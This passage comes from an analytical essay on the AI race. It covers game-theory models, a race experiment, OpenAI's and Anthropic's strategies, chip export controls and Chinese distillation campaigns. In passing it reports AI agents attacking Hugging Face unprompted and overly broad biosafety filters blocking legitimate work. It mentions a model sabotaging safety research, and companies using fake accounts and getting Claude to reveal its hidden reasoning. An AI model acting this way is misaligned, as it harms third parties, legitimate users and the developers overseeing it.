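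The bleaker assumption might suit the last few weeks of a close race, but it poorly describes late 2026, when the leading country is probably some months ahead. The suicide-region paper itself accepts that a leader could go back to weighing risks normally if monitoring confirmed that its rival was far from finished. It also warns that the same monitoring could cause a panic near the end, when a laggard that saw it was about to lose might deploy an unsafe system.

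The model's most useful result concerns a side that thinks it is safer than its rival:

advantage of deploying first = own safety × value of AGI − cost + *D* × (own safety − rival's safety)

Here *D* is the damage from a disaster, and safety is the probability of avoiding one. If *D* is 1,000 and a government thinks its own AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's 70 per cent, the last term adds 1,000 × 0.1 = 100, which raises the advantage of deploying first from 70 to 170. If *D* is 10,000, the last term adds 1,000. The people who fear a disaster most therefore have the strongest reason to race, as long as they think they are more careful than their rivals. The paper calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium".

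The arithmetic is correct, but a developer can easily be wrong about how much safer it is than its rival. If each side believes it is 10 percentage points safer than the other, both will feel the extra pressure to race, although at most one of them can be right. A developer must also compare its rival's safety with its own safety after hurrying. If hurrying cut its own figure from 80 to 70 per cent, the saviour premium would fall to zero. At 60 per cent, the premium would be −100, which is a reason to let the rival go first.

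### Sharing the prize

In all these models, the race becomes less dangerous if losing is less bad. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added to the model by Armstrong and colleagues a promise that the winning company will give part of its enormous profits to good causes. If the winner gives away half, and the companies value the gifts as much as winning, enmity is halved. With a lead of 0.2 and an original enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster then falls from 60 to 20 per cent. If the companies instead consider the gifts 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, the chance falls only to 36 per cent.

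Bova and colleagues found that companies would often gain by signing the promise, especially when the race was most dangerous. They suggest making it binding only if every competitor signs. Enforcement is the weak point, because a company powerful enough to win the race might also be able to ignore a court.

The suicide-region paper finds that giving the loser half the prize would remove the rush to deploy. With the numbers above, a 49 per cent share would make each side wait as long as is best for the two combined. The paper also considers requiring a developer to put down a deposit, which it would lose if it deployed AI without a safety certificate. The ideal deposit would be twice what a global disaster would cost one side, which nobody could pay, but the paper argues that a smaller deposit would still discourage recklessness.

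These proposals suit companies better than governments, because a company can give away half its profits, but it is hard to see how a government could give away half of a decisive strategic advantage.

### What happens when developers copy one another

All these models assume that rivals calculate carefully. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes that developers imitate whoever is doing well. In its model, unsafe developers work *s* times as fast as safe ones but lose everything with probability *p*.

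Suppose the prize for finishing matters much more than earnings along the way. Two unsafe developers then share it *s* times as soon as two safe ones, but they are better off only if *s*(1 − *p*) is above 1, where *p* is the risk of working unsafely. When unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, everyone would therefore do better by being safe once the risk passes 33 per cent. But safe behaviour doesn't spread by imitation until the risk passes 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78 per cent. Between those two figures, developers copy one another's unsafe work even though they would all do better if everyone were safe.

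Han and colleagues found that this range widens with more competitors. In a very long race, where steady earnings matter more than the final prize, developers may instead be too cautious. A regulator therefore needs to know how close the finish is.

How rivals respond also depends on who copies whom. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) placed simulated developers in networks. The results hardly changed when every developer had the same number of connections, but unsafe behaviour became much rarer when a few had many connections and most had few. They suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry through a small number of well-connected developers. However, their simulations used populations of up to about 1,000, while only a handful of companies are at the frontier of AI.

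### An experiment with people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested these ideas by analysing the choices of 338 participants, recruited online, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company competing against one other. In each round, they chose either safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps.

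In each round, both players earned 1 point if they both chose safe and 2 if they both chose unsafe. If only one chose unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. When the game ended, the player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, or the two split the prize if they were level. A winner who had played unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk grew with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

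The next table compares what two players could expect to earn in a game of average length (nine rounds) with how often people chose unsafe development from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Each earns if both always play safe | Each earns if both always play unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

Unsafe play was a reasonable choice when the maximum risk was 10 per cent. When it was 90 per cent, two cautious players could expect to earn more than eight times as much as two reckless ones, yet people still chose unsafe development more than half the time.

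The researchers had expected that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and that a person's general willingness to take risks would predict their choices. The results supported neither expectation. They then searched the data for other patterns, so their main findings are suggestive and need another experiment to confirm them.

The clearest pattern was retaliation. In one analysis, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by 2.4, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. But Fernández Domingos and Han also ran the type of analysis they had committed to in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others. In that analysis, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds by only 1.3 for players who had just played safe, and the result fell just short of statistical significance.

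The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, which would turn an even chance into 57 per cent. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the analysis left out each player's first move. Among players who had just played unsafe, those ahead were instead slightly more likely to do so again.

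The experiment gives some support to the idea that players become more reckless when their rivals are reckless, and less to the idea that they do so when they fall behind. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas in a real race the damage would fall on everyone, which gives each side less reason to be careful. On the other hand, governments have far more at stake than the £2 in the experiment, and they can talk to each other.

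The best recent real-world example, Beijing's push for Chinese companies to match Mythos, also suggests that when one side speeds up, its rivals do too. It doesn't show whether those companies sacrificed any safety to catch up.

### Playing out the race

Wargames allow more complicated responses than a choice between safe and unsafe. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes one called Intelligence Rising, which typically has four teams representing governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A game takes four to five hours, and Ross Gruetzemacher, a Wichita State University professor who co-created it, told Axios that attempts to make it much shorter don't work. The creators also made an online version but find the board game more instructive.

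In a game where governments and companies are separate teams, a company can resist its own government, which can't happen in a model with two players. One lesson Axios drew from such a game was that AI could develop in wildly different ways. Planners can use these games to find responses they hadn't considered, but the games are much less useful for estimating how likely those responses are, because the designers decide which technologies exist and the players know that nobody will be hurt.

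### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat the United States as one competitor, but its companies are also racing one another. Suppose the leading American company has a domestic rival 0.05 behind it, with an enmity of 0.2, and a Chinese rival 0.2 behind it, with an enmity of 0.8. By the formula Δ/*e*, each rival limits the leader's safety to 0.25, because the domestic rival's closeness offsets its lower enmity. If Washington doubled the company's lead over the Chinese rival, the company would be no safer, because the domestic rival would still be just as close.

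Espionage links the two sides' capabilities, which the models treat as separate. Suppose a leader that is 0.2 ahead gains another 0.2, but its rival steals three-quarters of the improvement. The lead grows only to 0.25. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.5, whereas without the theft it would have reached 0.8.

Governments also don't make decisions like a single person. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* acknowledges that an American president's party wants to win the next election and may choose a policy that helps it now but harms the country later. China's response would likewise depend on officials who want AI in factories and on companies with their own ambitions. The paper also notes that the loser might keep building its own superintelligence after the race, creating another chance of catastrophe.

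A rival may sabotage the leader's progress instead of speeding up its own. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China and finds that both choose sabotage, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of striking first to the model makes the rivalry worse. Root also finds that if shared dangers accumulate, they could create the conditions for cooperation.

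Most of the theoretical models also leave out learning from accidents. The suicide-region paper predicts that even serious "warning shots" won't slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. By the formulas in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, however, an accident that raised both governments' estimate of *C* from 1 to 3 would move two evenly matched states from a certain race to mutual distrust, where an agreement is possible. The effect might also depend on whose accident it was. A disaster in a Chinese laboratory could persuade Americans that AI is dangerous, or that China is careless and they must win the race.

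## Choosing a role for a safety-minded project

A safety-minded project can't make laws or treaties, so its main decision is what part to play in the race. It has five options, which rest on different assumptions.

| Role | How it is meant to help | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Lead the field | A careful project builds transformative AI first, or spends its lead on safety | It stays more careful than its rivals and slows down once it is ahead |
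| Stay near the front | Rivals copy its safeguards and governments listen to it | Its influence lowers the risk by more than its competition raises it |
| Assist another careful project | The race has one competitor fewer, and the remaining project has a longer lead | It trusts the rival and admits that the rival is winning |
| Do safety work without building frontier models | Developers get better safety methods and independent tests | Researchers can study the best models, and developers act on what they find |
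| Leave and oppose | The race loses skilled people, and the public pushes for restraint | Leaving changes more than staying would |

### OpenAI's wish to be first

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. Altman thought "almost definitely not", so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In the email, which became public through a lawsuit between the two men, he gave no evidence that Google would be worse. A month later Altman suggested that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide what that meant in doubtful cases.

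OpenAI started that December, and its founders soon became preoccupied with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind's chance of succeeding within two or three years would probably pass 10 per cent, and that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". American planners had also preferred to overestimate their rival during the missile gap. Musk thought it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", and told his colleagues to offer researchers more money.

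Trying to lead was expensive. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, argued that OpenAI needed the best results in the field every year and had to expand from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible. Nine days later Musk forwarded an article about China's AI plans and warned that the Chinese would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Greg Brockman, another co-founder, agreed and outlined a path from non-profit to for-profit company to government project. In two years OpenAI's leaders had gone from fearing that Google would win to fearing that China would, and they had treated both fears as reasons to grow.

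By September the founders also feared one another. Sutskever and Brockman told Musk in an email that the proposed company could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil over avoiding AI*. Futurism quotes another line from the emails, which describes OpenAI's goal as "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Musk left the board in 2018.

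OpenAI reached the front of the field, but there is little sign that this made the race safer than it would have been with Google ahead. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had changed its mission statement six times in nine tax filings and finally removed every reference to safety. The company says the new wording serves the same goal. A tax form is weak evidence either way, and the behaviour of OpenAI's agents matters more. In 2026 a swarm of them attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei cites that attack as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, and notes that similar but milder incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

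Sutskever later tried to lead by a different route, co-founding Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The company planned to build a safe superintelligence before selling anything. A company without products has no customers pressing it to release a model early, but it still has a reason to finish before its rivals, and outsiders can't test its models without access to them. In late 2025 Sutskever said he had come to see more value in letting the public experience powerful AI gradually.

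### The promise to help a rival

OpenAI's founders knew that a race could leave no time for safety. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The Charter also said that OpenAI had to be on the cutting edge, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

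The model from *Racing to the Precipice* gives some idea of what such a promise could achieve. In the earlier example, the leading American company's domestic and Chinese rivals each limit its safety to 0.25. If the domestic rival only stopped, the Chinese rival would still hold the leader to 0.25. If the domestic rival joined the leader and added 0.1 to its capability, the lead over China would grow from 0.2 to 0.3. With the Chinese rival's enmity at 0.8, the leader's safety would rise to 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.38. Assisting is therefore better than dropping out. But a third American company close behind would cancel most of the benefit, and there are now several such companies.

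OpenAI's promise to stop and assist is still formally in place. When the company restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general made it a condition that the new company use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission (Delaware News, 2025). The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the company to publish the Charter. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), written by critics of the original plan, welcomes this as a renewed commitment to the promise. It adds that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it isn't. The attorneys general could probably take action if OpenAI repudiated the Charter, but they probably couldn't make the company help a competitor.

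OpenAI no longer gives the promise much prominence. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, listed five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. In June, OpenAI (2026) said these principles guide its work. None includes a promise to stop competing. Altman does expect periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That would be valuable, but OpenAI would then carry on.

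There is no public record of OpenAI applying the promise. It came closest in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman and approached Anthropic about a merger. Anthropic declined, Altman returned within days, and the two companies kept competing.

The Charter's trigger, a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, may now be close. If AI able to replace the best human researchers arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, several companies might meet that condition at once, and the Charter doesn't say what to do then. It also leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival is safety-conscious and ahead, and a company that has spent billions on winning will find reasons to decide that the rival isn't.

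### Anthropic's place near the front

Several of Anthropic's founders worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI before starting the company. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives their original argument for building frontier models. It argues that the most serious dangers might appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how methods change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will probably require large models too.

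The founders acknowledged that this research might speed up the technology they feared. Anthropic trained the first version of its model, Claude, in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research and didn't release it until other companies' public models had nearly caught up. Four years later, Anthropic's models are often the best in the world.

Anthropic's second argument, which Amodei (2026) calls the "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is that it can influence its competitors. It publishes safety methods that others can adopt and tries to make careful behaviour attractive to employees and customers, so that competitors have to match it. Amodei stresses that this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. For example, when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down.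 After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

Anthropic can point to some results. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Anthropic (2026) says such policies helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. More recently, OpenAI followed Anthropic in letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

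But the company's own review found that the policy had failed in an important way. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and competitors to act. In biology, its models came to pass most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't prove that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available before such studies could finish. Meanwhile, federal policy moved towards competitiveness. The race to the top has so far spread measures that companies can adopt while still competing, such as written policies and filters for dangerous requests, but there is much less evidence that it can make them willing to stop.

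### How Anthropic's policy treats its rivals

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. It allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version added that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones.

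In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the general commitment to pause. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported. Anthropic argues in the policy that if a responsible developer stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the responsible one could no longer do useful safety research.

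Anthropic's promises in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) depend on what competitors do. The first two rows below apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay as needed until it can make a strong case for safety, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
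| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety | To match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
| It is level with a careless competitor | Nothing specific, though it "would strongly consider" a pause |

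The last situation is the most dangerous and also the most likely, because the leading American companies are so close to each other. The threshold may be near, since METR estimated in November that Anthropic was already improving its models about twice as fast as before.

The condition in the second row is also hard to meet, because a single careless company releases Anthropic from the promise. If four competitors matter and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of proving itself careful, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent. If every company adopted the same rule, each could wait for the others.

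Still, people who see only a broken promise underrate Anthropic's reasoning. Stopping alone might achieve little, and a company that expects to abandon a commitment under pressure should say so beforehand. The new policy also allows Anthropic to pause when no rule requires a pause, and in November the company delayed training its next model without waiting for anyone else. But outsiders could tell from the original commitment what Anthropic would do in the hardest case, which the new one mostly leaves to the company's judgement.

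### Whether the influence is worth the speed

Amodei concedes that there is "a real tension" in Anthropic's position. A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic encourages its competitors to run two races, one to superintelligence and one to better safety. That might be worthwhile if the best current safety practices were nearly good enough. Mowshowitz thinks they are "woefully inadequate" and that the race to superintelligence therefore does more harm than the safety race does good. He adds that Anthropic could have much of the same influence from second place.

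Some invented numbers show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose AI developers together have a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and Anthropic's influence as the leader cuts this to 16 per cent. In second place, Anthropic would have half the influence and cut the risk only to 18 per cent, but it wouldn't speed anyone up. Leading is then better only if the extra speed adds less than two percentage points to the risk. Nobody has measured how much Anthropic's influence lowers the risk or how much the extra speed raises it.

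In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, made a similar complaint. He cited deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on automating AI research, the weakened scaling policy and an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces the complaint and Amodei's reply.

Amodei replied that the race to the top is "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier. He called the computing deals ordinary business and said the second-place comment could have been handled better. He also listed choices that had cost Anthropic money. Its safeguards against biological weapons block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them, and it refuses to sell to companies controlled from China. It also delayed the general release of its Mythos-class models, and probably lost much of a several-month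 lead as a result.

These sacrifices are evidence against the idea that Anthropic's talk of safety is only marketing, but they are weaker evidence that Anthropic doesn't speed up the race. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse, but the company can still use the model in its own research. Amodei himself writes that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, which contradicts the comment about second place.

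Anthropic also argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. That may justify keeping America ahead, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has to lead, since OpenAI or Google would probably take its place if it slowed down alone. To justify its own speed, Anthropic needs to show that it is safer than those companies by enough to make up for pushing them to go faster.

### Working without a frontier model

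MIRI is the oldest project that tried to make AI safe without building the most capable systems. Its researchers spent years on the mathematics of how an advanced AI should reason and make decisions. In 2020 MIRI said its main recent line of research had largely failed, and in 2024 it turned to persuading governments to halt the race. Much of its early work came before anyone knew what advanced AI would look like, which supports Anthropic's point that researchers need real systems to study.

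Anthropic's 2023 argument that safety researchers need to train frontier models in order to study them is weaker now. METR studied AI progress inside Anthropic without training a frontier model of its own, and other outside evaluators now work inside the leading companies. Researchers elsewhere can study open-weight models that are only a few months behind. These options didn't exist in 2023, and they give a new safety project a good alternative to becoming another competitor.

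But evaluators depend on the companies they examine. They can't always publish what they find, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report showed, and they may be unable to stop a danger they report. Someone also has to build the models that outsiders study. The argument for doing safety work without building frontier models is therefore strongest for a project that doesn't exist yet, because other companies will build those models whatever it does.

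### Leaving

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned on 8 September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. In a post quoted by Harici, he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly", and accused both of racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He also called on other employees to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

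A resignation can slow a company a little by removing a skilled worker, but the effect is small at a large company, which can usually find someone else to take over. A resignation matters more as evidence. Coxon left two months before his shares would have vested, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's value. An employee who gives up a fortune to issue a warning is more believable than one who stands to profit from it. By the next day his post had more than 115 million views. Joseph Rotblat had no such audience because he had to keep his reasons for leaving the Manhattan Project secret. Anthropic says in its policy that it won't use contracts to stop former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

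Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Both men were worried about recursive self-improvement, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) gives as Coxon's motive. But Amodei does not cite the resignation as a reason in his essay, and the timing alone can't show that the resignation had any effect.

Whether a person should leave depends partly on their job. The company loses someone who was making its models more capable when a pretraining researcher quits, but if a safety researcher quits, it may race just as fast with fewer people looking for problems. If most of the worried employees left, those who remained would also be less likely to object when it mattered. Staying is easier to defend for someone who has the authority to delay a model and has decided what would make them use that authority.

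### Deciding in advance when to stop racing

An AI project can write the stopping rule that the Manhattan Project lacked, and do so while stopping is still cheap. What the rule should test depends on why the project is racing:

- If the reason is a hostile rival, the project should name it and estimate how long the rival will need to catch up. A project that needs four months of safety work and is six months ahead can do the work and still be first.
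- If the reason is that the project is more careful than others, outside evaluators should compare it with whichever competitor would probably win in its place. If they can't find a clear difference, beating that competitor is no longer a safety measure, and the project should consider assisting it.
- If the reason is influence, the project should list the costly practices it wants others to copy and set a date. If competitors have copied only the cheap ones by then, it should try another role.
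- If the project believes it can control what it builds, it should say what would change its mind. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, but thezvi sees no explanation of how Anthropic would find out. One possible test is a model that keeps sabotaging safety research after two serious attempts to retrain it.

Anthropic's trouble with biology tests shows that results will often be unclear, so the rule also has to cover that case. Anthropic added the safeguards when it couldn't rule out the danger, and a project could treat doubts about control the same way.

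The people who apply the rule should gain nothing from ignoring it. OpenAI's non-profit has a safety committee that can halt the release of a model, but Not For Private Gain points out that all but one of the non-profit's directors also sat on the company's board in late 2025. The non-profit will also receive extra shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a reason to prefer speed.

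Finally, the rule should be hard to weaken at the last minute. Anthropic had committed to pause, but it rewrote that commitment before its models reached the levels at which keeping it might have been very expensive. It announced the change openly, but the new policy took effect the same day. A project could instead require a year's notice for any change that weakens its rule, and let changes that strengthen it take effect at once.

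## Holding a rival back instead of speeding up

A leader can also lengthen its lead by slowing the follower. In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, a longer lead lets the leader be safer, whether the leader sped up or the follower slowed down. Unlike speeding up, slowing the follower doesn't make dangerous AI arrive sooner. But restrictions meant to slow a rival may make its government fear defeat more, which the model treats as greater enmity. If the restrictions increased both the lead and the enmity by half, the leader would be no safer than before.

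### How the controls work

The United States tries to keep the best AI chips out of China. With Japan and the Netherlands, it also tries to keep out the machines that make them. Since October 2022, according to McGuire in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the United States has banned the sale to China of any AI chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020. Officials rate a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), the number of trillions of operations it performs each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 16,000.

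Nvidia then designed chips that fell just below the limits. In October 2023 officials closed that loophole by limiting performance density, a chip's processing power per unit of area, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains.

The controls on equipment matter at least as much, because they limit what China can make for itself. The Dutch company ASML doesn't sell China its most advanced machines for printing circuits. McGuire says this has left SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, stuck with roughly the technology behind the A100. AI chips also need stacks of very fast memory. Washington restricted this memory in December 2024, and Epoch AI considers it Huawei's main bottleneck.

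In its May 2026 paper on competition with China, Anthropic estimates Huawei's output of computing power at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. These figures match McGuire's generous case, in which Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. McGuire's central estimate is under 3 per cent in 2026 and 1 per cent in 2027. SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about Huawei and calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Huawei's processors a year if it made nothing else on its advanced production lines. However, Huawei couldn't turn them all into working AI chips without enough memory.

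### Sales, smuggling and rented chips

China has far more computing power than Huawei's output suggests. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated in April 2026 that China could use about an eighth of the world's AI compute.

Some of this comes from legal sales. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip about 18 months behind its best, with the US government taking 25 per cent of the sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions*. Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that the administration had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies by the end of May. Many may never have arrived, because Beijing told some companies to buy H200s only in special circumstances. McGuire calculated that three million H200s would give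 China more computing power than its own factories could provide until 2028 or 2029.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate draws on two methods. The first adds up the shipments alleged in indictments and news investigations, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by how much each one sells, which gives about 700,000. Both methods depend on guesses, and the share of smuggling that comes to light could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent.

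Smugglers have also deceived inspectors. In December 2025 an American officer visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia to check on a company's servers. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* describes an indictment alleging that the officer saw dummies with stickers peeled from the real servers, which were in China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling, but he told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed it was happening.

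Until November, Chinese companies could also legally rent the chips they couldn't buy. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their best models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The think tank IFP estimates that rented chips supply 24 per cent of China's AI compute and smuggled chips 22 per cent, according to Mint.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this renting. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre, anywhere, that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 750 H100s. They also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Owners of chips already installed have until February to get a licence or drop their larger Chinese customers.

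The rule has several weak points. It exempts ordinary commercial work, but Alibaba and ByteDance run shops and video services as well as training models. Some small data-centre companies with only Chinese customers may smuggle their chips into China instead. Washington had only eight export-control officers abroad last year, though it expects to have 20 by the end of December. The rule may also face legal trouble. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and had supported a bill to give it authority over the practice. Congress may soon require chips to report their location. Nvidia has built the technology to do this but opposes making it compulsory.

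If better enforcement cut China off from all its rented chips, it would keep 76 per cent of its compute. At IFP's rate of 3.25 months per doubling, it would fall behind by another 3.25 × log₂(1/0.76), or 1.3 months. Losing its smuggled chips too would bring the total to 2.9 months. Nobody can recover most of the smuggled chips, so the immediate gain would be smaller, but it would grow as China missed out on newer chips. Companies that train mainly on rented chips would lose more than the national average.

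### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic's paper describes two scenarios, one in which the United States closes these loopholes and one in which it leaves them open. In the first, Washington has cut off smuggling, foreign data centres and unauthorized copying by 2028. American models have the long lead that Anthropic hopes for, and China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American companies achieve in 2028. Most of the world uses American AI, which gives Washington more influence when it negotiates with Beijing over safety.

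In the second scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are still a few months behind, but China puts them to use faster in its economy and armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba also sell cheap data centres to poorer countries. The two companies can spare their own chips for this because American chips serve the Chinese market.

China does well in the second scenario without ever having the best model. That weakens the case for concentrating on the lead in model quality, because holding China back by another year wouldn't make American businesses or the Pentagon adopt AI any faster. Anthropic recommends promoting American AI abroad, but it regards model quality as the most important part of the competition.

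The paper also leaves out some likely futures. China might build a strong chip industry despite the controls, or American companies might gain a two-year lead and use it to race one another. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of treating its beliefs as doctrine and refusing to consider contrary evidence. That is too harsh, because the paper answers the objection that controls encourage Chinese self-sufficiency, though Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer.

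### Copying by distillation

Distillation helps Chinese companies get round the chip controls, and IFP estimates that it is worth as much to them as having four times as many chips. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, 13 million of them by MiniMax. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

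The campaigns disclosed in September, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), were much larger.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
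| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Most of these companies wanted Claude's reasoning, the working it produces before answering, which can teach another model how to solve similar problems. Anthropic normally shows users only a summary of this reasoning. Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to make Claude restore the full version in a later session. Both also secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and saved the replies. One of Moonshot's users, probably linked to the Chinese army, uploaded surveillance records of a person in Chengdu, and Moonshot sent these records to an American company.

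On 8 September three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published their own accusations. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' AI strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

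The evidence that Chinese companies copied American models is strong, but the claim that copying is the core of their strategy needs more support. The agencies list GPT-5, released in August 2025, among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 first came out in early 2025, so they may mean later versions. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Fable 5 had been public for less than seven weeks when Kimi K3 appeared. Copying could have improved Kimi K3 in that time, but it could hardly have supplied most of the model's abilities. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence called the gains "substantial" but could not measure them precisely, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*.

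Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* reports that China called the charges "unfounded accusations" and said the whole industry uses distillation. Anthropic is also in an awkward position as an accuser. It paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries (Fortune, 2026).

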